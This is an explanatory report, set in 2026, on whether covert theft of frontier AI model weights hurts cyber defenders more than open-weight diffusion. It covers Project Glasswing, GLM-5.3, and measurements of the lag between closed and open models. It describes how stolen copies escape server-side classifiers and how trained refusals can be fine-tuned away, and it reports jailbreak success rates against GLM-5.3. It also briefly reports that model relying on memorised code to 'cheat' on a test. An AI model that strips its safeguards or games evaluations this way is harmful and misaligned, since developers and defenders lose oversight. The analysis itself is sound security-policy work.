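# Why secret theft of AI model weights costs defenders more than the open spread of the same capability

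## What is a defensive window, and what can close it?

A defensive window is the time during which defenders have a capability that likely attackers do not yet have. Such windows matter in computer security because someone who can find a flaw in a program can either report it for repair or use it to break in. In 2026 AI models became better at this work than most human specialists, and a few of the companies that train them gave chosen defenders early access so that they could repair as much as possible before others caught up. Every window eventually closes, either publicly, when someone announces another model with the same capability, or secretly, when someone copies the original model.

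### Weights, access and safeguards

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND, an American research institute, described them in a 2024 study of weight security as the parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Whoever has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But the weights are computer files, so copying them costs almost nothing by comparison.

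With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers' software sends requests and receives answers through an API connected to servers run by the developer or its partners. The developer can therefore log a request, refuse it, or cut off the account that sent it. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. Both categories vary (some developers also publish the training data and code, and some closed models have no outside users), but whether the weights are public determines who can watch what the model does.

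Safeguards are measures that limit misuse. Developers train some of them into the model, so that it refuses certain requests. They also filter requests and answers, monitor accounts and ban users, but these measures run on the servers around the model, so they are lost when it runs on someone else's machine. Trained refusals remain in the copied weights, but the new holder can remove them, for example by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on chosen examples. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a known weakness of open-weight models. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, an adversary who obtained a closed model's weights could do the same and then distribute the unrestricted version at scale. Developers also cannot recall weights once they are out. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users but doesn't affect copies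 people have already stored.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses it. Writing an exploit has usually taken scarce expertise. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Anthropic's previous best, Claude Opus 4.6, on a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and had a complete exploit the next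 morning.

The same researchers used the model to find flaws that had survived decades of human review. One was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The bug turned up in a series of a thousand runs that cost under $20,000 in total. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for any of this. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so there is good reason to expect that other companies pursuing the same improvements will get it too.

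Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that exploit-writing was a primary reason for Mythos Preview's restricted rollout. They were most worried that the model could build the pieces of an exploit and then combine them into a complete attack. The research group Epoch AI provides some outside support for their view of the jump in ability. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, and concluded that the model was a major advance in that skill.

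Anthropic's programme for limited access has the name Project Glasswing. In the announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company listed twelve launch organisations, itself included:

- Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, which run large cloud services
- Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA
- the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks
- the bank JPMorganChase
- the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software
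- Anthropic

More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Participants could use the model through Anthropic's API and three cloud platforms, but did not get the weights.

Carlini and colleagues wanted the head start to let defenders begin securing the most important systems before models of similar ability became broadly available. They expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run, and point to the example of fuzzers, earlier tools that feed a program malformed input until it crashes. People feared that fuzzers would help attackers, and they did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. The worry is that in the meantime attackers may be quicker to use the new models than defenders are to repair old code.

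By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to the first progress update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

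Finding a flaw does not remove it. Somebody must confirm that the flaw is real, report it to the people who maintain the software and write a patch, and then users must install the patch. Anthropic published a separate count for open-source software that makes the delay visible:

| Open-source flaws rated high or critical, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Assessed by security firms or Anthropic staff | 1,752 |
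| Of those assessed, a real flaw of any severity | 1,587 |
| Of those assessed, a real flaw of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

If the share that held up under assessment applies to the rest, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are real and serious, and maintainers had patched some 2% of those. Anthropic explained that industry convention allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public, that much of that time was still left, and that some patches probably went uncounted. But it also acknowledged a shortage of people. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow its reports down. The backlog is the set of known or findable weaknesses that defenders have not yet repaired, and a defensive window is worth about as much as the part of the backlog they clear before it closes.

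The security writer Bruce Schneier (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*) called the programme a fantastic PR move, denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that almost nothing had been patched while Anthropic withheld the details others would need to check its figures. The complaint about details is fair, although Anthropic could hardly publish unpatched flaws. He may well be right about finding bugs too, but the case for restricting the model still largely holds because it rested mostly on writing exploits, where the Firefox comparison and Epoch AI's benchmarks both show a large gap.

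Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the programme, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The company expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. This forecast is the nearest thing there is to an official closing date for the window, and it implies a head start of roughly 8 to 14 months from the April launch. In October Anthropic moved the members into its wider Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for one of three tiers of access.

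### Four ways to lose the head start

The developer can end the window itself by releasing the model widely. It can then choose the date and warn defenders beforehand, and its filters and account monitoring still apply to everyone who uses the model. Anthropic said from the beginning that it wanted to make models of this class generally available once it had strong enough safeguards, but in May it judged that no company, including itself, had them yet.

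A defensive window can shrink when a rival builds an equally capable closed model and offers it through an API. In late June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was already ahead of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on key benchmarks. The window need not close completely, because attackers still have to get past the rival's checks on who may use the model and for what. Much therefore depends on how careful the rival is.

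An open-weight model can reach the same level. The Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released them under a permissive licence, according to the education company DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by only 4 to 7 months. Some observers conclude that keeping such models away from criminals is hopeless. A commentator at Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that governments should prepare for everyone to have a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer, and should put their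 effort into better security instead.

Finally, someone such as an outside hacker or an employee can steal the weights, which gives them the original model without having to train one. Weight theft is covert when neither the developer nor the defenders learn of it. Bengio and colleagues point out that thieves would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push companies towards safe deployment.

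Distillation and unauthorised use are also easy to confuse with weight theft. In distillation, a company collects another model's answers and trains its own model on them. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reports that in September three American security agencies accused China-based AI companies of doing this to American models. Distillation can help a rival or an open-weight developer catch up sooner, but it produces a different model, and the requests have to go through the original developer's servers. Unauthorised use means using a running model without permission. A small group of outsiders did this with Mythos Preview in April, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which did not suggest that anyone had copied the model's weights.

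### The public record on theft

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights, although intruders had breached leading AI companies in other ways, for instance through Microsoft's email systems. No confirmed case appears to have come to light in the year since. This is weak reassurance, because an undetected theft would not appear in the public record.

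The defences also may not hold against a government. RAND's study set out five levels of security for weights. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, a summary of that report, that a company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a state.

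### The same ability on the same day

The theft of Mythos Preview's weights might hurt defenders more than the release of an open-weight model that matches it, even if both happened on the same day. Either way, an attacker could run the model on private machines and strip out its refusals. If anything, the open release looks worse, since it arms every attacker at once, while a theft may arm only one.

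The argument that secret theft harms defenders more than open spread rests on three claims. Defenders do not learn that the window has closed. The developer cannot see misuse of the stolen copy, because its logs and bans cover only its own servers. Repairs continue at a pace set by a deadline that has already passed. Different writers support different parts of this argument, but nobody seems to have published it as a whole, so each claim needs its own evidence.

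## What do defenders learn when a capability spreads in the open?

The secrecy of a theft would make little difference to defenders if they usually missed open releases too, so it matters how much they learn when a capability spreads in public, and how soon. The best case is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August 2026. It is an example of visible diffusion, the spread of a capability through announced models that outsiders can notice and test. It is also the case closest to Project Glasswing, because Anthropic judged the model comparable to Mythos Preview.

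### June and July: models that fell short

Z.ai released the weights of an earlier model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. Nine days later, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported security researchers' concern that advanced hacking was becoming much cheaper and easier to get. At that point, defenders knew that researchers were worried but not how capable the model was.

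The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, had an answer within about three weeks. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of relying on Z.ai's API. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) included ExploitBench, a test that Carnegie Mellon University researchers built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each of up to 16 steps, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker likes, and the score is the percentage of available credit. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%.

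CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help attackers. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building an exploit without any stated bad purpose. An attacker could therefore get help just by leaving out the motive, even before removing the model's trained refusals.

In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3 and promised to release the weights by the 27th. The British and American institutes tested it together and published their findings on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It never ran its own code on the target, which the strongest models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. It did complete a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts, so owners of weakly defended networks had some reason to worry. The news was fairly good for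 everyone else, because the strongest open-weight model about to be released could not do what had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

### August: two weeks' notice

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. According to *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* (杨, 2026), Z.ai wanted to harden the model to limit its use in attacks while keeping its value for defence. Axios reported that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments during those two weeks.

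Z.ai published benchmark scores with the announcement. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives them from the page that accompanies the weights. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, the model scored 84.5, slightly above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its ExploitBench score had more than doubled, from 24.4 for GLM-5.2 to 54.4, though Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were still ahead there. A defender could set that beside the scores that government testers had already published:

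| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 24.4 | Z.ai, in Cornelißen |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32 | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1 | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open after two weeks | 54.4 | Z.ai, in Cornelißen |
| Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2 | CAISI |

The comparison is rough, since Z.ai graded its own model and CAISI wrote its own version of the test. But both had scored GLM-5.2, and their results differed by only three points. So it was reasonable to conclude in mid-August that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits, six weeks before Anthropic published the same conclusion.

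Defenders could also act on the announcement. Z.ai opened a disclosure site on the same day and claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical. Some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software, so organisations that run these products knew where to expect urgent patches. Maintainers of open-source projects could ask for a free scan of their public code. Everyone had until around 28 August to repair or disconnect their most exposed systems. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the warning as a direct response to the launch.

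The best-supported release date for the GLM-5.3 weights is 28 August. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), published on 29 August, reports that Z.ai had announced the release the previous evening, and Cornelißen also gives 28 August. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives 25 August, three days earlier than promised. That date may come from confusion with GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model whose weights were already out by 27 August, as TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026) shows.

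From 28 August, anyone with suitable hardware could run GLM-5.3 privately. Cornelißen puts the minimum at 217 GB and calls this hurdle brutal, but a criminal group or a mid-sized company can rent machines that large. The licence is no obstacle either. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists the MIT licence, which is very permissive, but Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3*, lists the company's own licence. According to IT之家, that licence allows commercial use and requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to sell access to the model.

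Defenders also gained, because companies outside Project Glasswing could now search their own code with a model of roughly the same class, without sending that code to anyone. According to Axios, the model-hosting company Hugging Face said it had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after the safeguards on leading American models kept them from helping.

### September and October: outsiders check the claim

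Until September, the main evidence about GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from its developer, Z.ai. On 17 September CAISI published its own assessment, which found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. A security team that had ignored Z.ai's scores as marketing could now cite a government assessment when asking its managers for staff or for permission to take systems offline.

Then, on 29 September, Anthropic staff published their own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), writing that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models,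 so the emphasis on safeguards suits its business. But it had also built Mythos Preview and could compare the two models directly, which few outsiders could do.

This is about as clear a public signal as defenders can expect that a window has closed, because the company that opened it announced that it was over and gave its evidence. The news also spread quickly beyond AI specialists. Within three days, Abdullahi (2026) was explaining it to corporate security teams in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

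More results followed in October. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios drawn from real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once and refused none. Irregular called this its strongest result for an open-weight model. On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation, which found the model more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Neither evaluator needed the developer's cooperation, because the weights were public.

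Irregular also found a reason to be careful with such scores. In a separate test, its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on a version of the code memorized in training. A model can use the original to spot a planted change without understanding why the change is dangerous. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it may not distort comparisons between models much, but it could exaggerate how well any of them would do on unfamiliar software.

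### How testers measure the lag

Defenders would prefer to know in advance how long they have before an open release. To estimate this, testers measure the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. They run both kinds of model on the same tasks, find the closed model whose performance is closest to the open-weight model's, and count the months between the two release dates.

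The July study from Britain's AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months using two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. AISI graded them by the experience a person would need, from a technical background with little security knowledge (18 tasks) to ten years or more in the field (8 tasks). Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months before it. V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched a closed model five months older.

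The other kind of test was a simulated network. The main one, called "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI thinks would take a human expert some 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and this result sets the upper end of the range. AISI trusts it less than the result from the short tasks because there are fewer networks than tasks, and because it is hard to tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. The networks also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

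AISI had run similar internal tests on open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and these had trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the lag had shortened. If anything, the new figure slightly overstates the lag, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. The price of an attack had fallen as well. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run on a network cost about $85 with either of the Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

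CAISI reached a similar answer by another method. It combines results from several benchmarks using item response theory, a technique from educational testing that jointly estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is. A gain of 400 points on the resulting scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which raises a 50% chance of success to about 91%. GLM-5.2, released in June, scored similarly to Opus 4.6, released in February. Two institutes with partly different tests both arrived at about four months, which is good evidence for the figure, at least for that one model.

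The most recent estimate comes from Epoch AI, whose cybersecurity index combines many benchmark results into a single score. An entry dated 16 October on its *Open-weight models* page ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, with a score that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. That lag is longer than the one for general AI ability, which Epoch AI put at an average of four months since January 2026. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so their results don't show that the cyber lag has grown since July.

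Epoch AI's lag of 6 to 7 months, counted back from GLM-5.3's release, leads to late January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, yet Anthropic found the two models comparable. Both results can be right, because a model may trail by months on a blend of many tests and be nearly level on one of them. Which result matters depends on what the defender is afraid of. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mostly for its skill at writing exploits, and GLM-5.3 was only about three points behind on ExploitBench, so late August is the sensible date for the end of the window for that skill.

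### From a lag to a deadline

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, and turning it into a calendar date takes only an addition. Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April 2026. Adding the lag gives a range of dates by which a comparable open-weight model should exist, and the range moves whenever someone publishes a better estimate or announces a model:

| What defenders could go by | Public since | Implied end of the window |
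|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months | 2 June | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| Lag of 6 to 10 months, for models from 2025 (AISI) | July | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| Lag of 4 to 7 months, for models from 2026 (AISI) | July | August to November 2026 |
| Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 | 14 August | About 28 August 2026 |

The weights came out on 28 August, four months and three weeks after Mythos Preview. A company that had planned around Anthropic's forecast would have expected them no earlier than December. If it had read AISI's study in July, it could have brought its deadline forward by four months, and on 14 August it could have replaced the range with a date.

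These revisions affect which repairs come first. With half a year left, a security team can let most patches go through the usual cycle of testing and scheduled maintenance. With two weeks left, it has to prioritize the systems exposed to the internet, accept the risk that a hurried patch breaks something, and switch off what it cannot repair in time. A team that misjudges the deadline will either waste effort on rushed repairs or leave systems dangerously exposed.

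The table is only weak evidence for the method, however. AISI based its range of 4 to 7 months on open-weight models that had caught up with closed models from November to February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, were among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured, and AISI wrote that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match them. The weights did arrive within the implied range, but this is a single case, and GLM-5.3 had not yet caught up with the April models on Epoch AI's index.

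Other forecasts differed a good deal. In June, Pukar Hamal, founder of SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the advanced chips and data to build a competitive frontier model. thenote.app's *China's new open-source model*, a summary of Axios' other June story, mentions Z.ai's plan for an open model to rival Fable by the end of the year. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months referred to many companies, so one early arrival in August does not refute it, but the forecast did little to prepare anyone for that arrival.

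Part of the reason is how Z.ai made the model. According to 杨, GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from post-training, the further training that follows the long and expensive main run. Z.ai gave it far more practice on long tasks, in a greater variety of simulated environments. Axios adds that this included practice at finding vulnerabilities. The two models launched only two months apart, and the ExploitBench score more than doubled. A forecaster who counted chips or watched for a new main training run would have had no warning. Z.ai seems to have been surprised too, since it wrote in the text published with the weights that the hacking skills had developed faster than expected.

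### What the public signal leaves out

An open release informs attackers as well as defenders. Z.ai's two weeks' notice also gave criminals two weeks to rent hardware and choose targets. Security fixes can help attackers too. On 29 October, Epoch AI's researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public in the browser's source code but had not yet reached users in an update. In one case, visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker copy files from the visitor's computer. Defenders can learn from this that they need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, but attackers can learn from the same report that the method works.

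Defenders who learn that a capability has spread also learn little about how many attacks will follow. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing a few weeks earlier that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, and more than a month after its release he saw little public evidence of change. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". By the end of the month he still largely held his view but was nervous about it.

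The rush of disclosures could mean that attackers had become more dangerous or that defenders had started to look harder. Lambert's best guess is that work on repairs had sped up out of public view. After GLM-5.3's release, anyone who wanted such a model could have one. That was reason enough to hurry, even for people who shared his doubts about how bad things would get.

The most serious gap is unannounced models, because every measurement described here covers models that their developers chose to release or at least show to testers. A government may have trained a strong model for its own hackers, and a company may be using one internally. Z.ai must have had GLM-5.3 before 14 August, since it published test results that day. Sometimes the public uses a model without knowing who made it. According to TechNode, GLM-5.3-Flash was tested publicly under the name Ox Alpha before Z.ai claimed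 it.

The date of an open release is therefore the latest date on which a window can have closed, since attackers who built or stole a model may have had the capability earlier. After 28 August, this no longer mattered much for deciding whether to hurry, because everyone had to assume that attackers had the capability. But in the twenty weeks before that, the public record showed defenders only that no open-weight model had caught up yet.

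## How much of the lead does a stolen copy take away?

Suppose someone had copied the weights of Mythos Preview during those twenty weeks. The simplest measure of the damage is how long the thief would have had the capability before other attackers. Anyone could download a comparable model from 28 August, so a thief who copied the weights on 7 June would have been a little under three months ahead. If that head start is the only harm, a theft is equivalent to an early release that reaches fewer people, and its secrecy makes no difference.

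### Counting the months

A thief who steals a closed model gains L − s months over waiting for an open-weight model to match it, where L is the lag in months between the closed model and its open-weight match, and s is the number of months from the closed model's launch to the theft. UK AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months. If L = 6 and s = 2, the thief gains four months, and defenders who expected to have the capability to themselves for six months get two. Capability depreciation is the lead lost, in months, when someone else gains an equal capability earlier than expected, so in this example it is four months.

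With L fixed at 6, the gain shrinks by one month for every month the thief is late:

| Time of the theft | Months defenders had alone | Months the thief gains | Share of the window lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month before launch | 0 | 7 | All |
| At launch | 0 | 6 | All |
| 1 month after | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| 2 months after | 2 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 months after | 4 | 2 | 33% |
| 5 months after | 5 | 1 | 17% |
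| 6 months after, or later | 6 | 0 | None |

RAND makes the same point as the bottom row, that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the model is public. The top row matters because developers finish models before they announce them. A thief who gets in before the announcement has the capability before any outside defender has begun to repair anything. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the theft of such unreleased models is the real risk to American interests.

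L is only a forecast until the open-weight model arrives, and an error in L changes the thief's gain as much as an equal error in the date of the theft. With s = 2, a lag of 4 months leaves the thief a gain of 2 months, and a lag of 7 months leaves a gain of 5. Any time the thief needs to get the model running reduces the gain by the same amount.

People reason with this sum, though probably nobody would defend it as a full theory of the harm. Banerjee comes closest to stating it in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short essay labeled "hastily written". Banerjee argues that if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, the weights of a leading model aren't worth much at the margin.

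### How fast a snapshot ages

Stolen weights stay as they were on the day of the theft, while the developer goes on training. Anthropic has replaced Mythos Preview three times since April. It launched Mythos 5 on 9 June at less than half the price. Mythos 5.1 went to vetted partners on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November.

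| Version | Released in 2026 | Weeks since the last version | Anthropic's comparison with the last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | | |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | 9 | Comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 12 | Equal or better across internal cyber tests |
| Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 10 | 76.3% against 61.7% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test |

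A thief who stole the weights on 7 June would have been one version behind within two days and three versions behind by November. The early improvements were small, and the big jump came last. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the new version scored 89.6% at rediscovering publicly catalogued flaws, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1, which cuts the share of missed flaws roughly in half.

A stolen copy that has fallen behind the developer's best model can still break into an unrepaired system in November as well as it could in June. It loses value to its holder when other attackers get the same ability, or when defenders repair the flaws it can find. A better model in the defenders' hands therefore reduces the stolen copy's value only to the extent that it leads to repairs. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) reports that some of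 the organisations in the company's limited-access programme found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure counts only the flaws found, and the earlier figures for open-source software showed that repairs can lag far behind.

A thief may also be able to steal again. An intruder who is still inside the developer's network can copy each new version as it appears, which keeps the stolen copy nearly up to date. Banerjee thinks a thief may get only one chance, because the developer would tighten its security afterwards, but would not be surprised if the thief got many. The developer will tighten security in response only if it finds out about the theft.

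### What comes with the weights

According to RAND, a thief with the weights and enough chips needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure engineers choose before training begins. Many employees have to know this small amount of information, and a thief might work it out from the weights.

The thief then has more than most paying customers do. Claude Fable 5.2, which is open to the public, and Mythos 5.2, open only to authorised organisations, share the same underlying model (Gangwar, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*) but have different safeguards. When Anthropic launched the first Fable model in June, the main new safeguards were classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about hacking, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead.

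In Anthropic's tests, these classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. Outsiders competing for a bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, although UK AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test. But the classifiers only work when the model is used through Anthropic's servers. Someone who copied the weights of Fable, an ordinary commercial product, would in effect have Mythos, with only the trained refusals left to remove.

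A stolen copy also keeps working when the official one is suspended. When Anthropic had to suspend Mythos 5 over the summer because of American export controls, a thief with a copy could have kept using it. Anthropic later restored the model for a set of American organisations, once the government approved.

### Chips

RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of leading models take up terabytes of storage, so running one takes a cluster of expensive chips. A thief with few chips could not offer the model to millions of users, but an attacker doesn't need to. Carlini and colleagues found the old OpenBSD bug in a series of runs that cost less than $20,000. Anthropic reports that one analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, spread over 138 code repositories, in twelve days. Booz Allen estimates that the review would otherwise have taken a larger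 team several months. A shortage of chips would limit how many attacks a thief could run at once, which would hinder a spy agency with a short list of targets less than a criminal group that wants to attack thousands of companies.

According to the Cipher Brief piece, the thief could get around the shortage by using the stolen model to train smaller and cheaper ones, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its own reasoning model, R1. This is distillation again, but the requests would go to the thief's private copy, where the original developer could not notice them.

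### The software around the model

A model on its own only produces text. To carry out an attack, it needs a harness, which is software that connects it to tools, gives it memory and lets it act on a machine. Developers and their customers build harnesses separately, so a thief who takes only the weights doesn't get one.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) provides recent evidence of how much a harness matters. The firm scored 18 models on its new Cyber Weapon Index, giving each an attacking machine and letting it type commands one at a time, without a harness. Half of the score measured whether the model could find vulnerabilities in compiled programs without seeing the source code. The other half measured how far it got in breaking into a defended corporate network, with full marks for reaching administrator control both with and without a stolen password to start from. Claude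 Mythos came first with 80 points out of 100, Grok-4.5 came second with 49, and Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller Anthropic model, came 15th with 13. Booz Allen then gave Sonnet a harness, and reports that it rivalled Mythos.

The lack of a harness is a small obstacle for a thief. Mythos took control of the network without one, and did so in every attempt when it had a stolen password. Booz Allen also considers the supporting software simple, cheap and widely available.

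The result also lowers the value of the theft. If a weaker model with good software can break into networks nearly as well, attackers may not need to wait L months for an open-weight model that matches the stolen one, and the thief's gain is smaller than L − s suggests. Booz Allen suspects that such combinations already exist but had not tested open-weight or Chinese models with well-tuned harnesses.

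This probably doesn't hold for finding new flaws. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the harness closes the whole 67-point gap between Sonnet and Mythos. That seems too strong, because Booz Allen describes the harness as helping weaker models through the last steps to a full takeover. On the vulnerability half of the index, Sonnet scored 0 and Mythos 74, and only Mythos analyzed a real, previously unknown flaw well enough to exploit it. A thief who wants to find new flaws would still get something from Mythos that a harness may not be able to supply.

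The index deserves some caution. Booz Allen is a consultancy that launched a product for disrupting AI attackers alongside it, so it benefits commercially from a finding that capable attackers are everywhere. It had also been a member of Anthropic's limited-access programme. The vulnerability score rests on two programs, one of which had a planted flaw that nearly every model found. Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is also flawed. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test by the software company Graphistry in which GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks, while Claude Opus in Graphistry's own harness solved 35. Since both the model and the software differed, the test can't show which caused the gap.

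The index shows how quickly the open models improved. In the first ranking, the best Chinese model scored 47 on breaking into the network, against 86 for Mythos. By the 28 October update, Booz Allen (2026) had given 70 to GLM-5.3-Flash, which anyone can run on their own computers. The gap with Mythos had narrowed from 39 points to 16 in little more than two months. Claude Opus 5 had meanwhile taken first place overall.

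### Know-how

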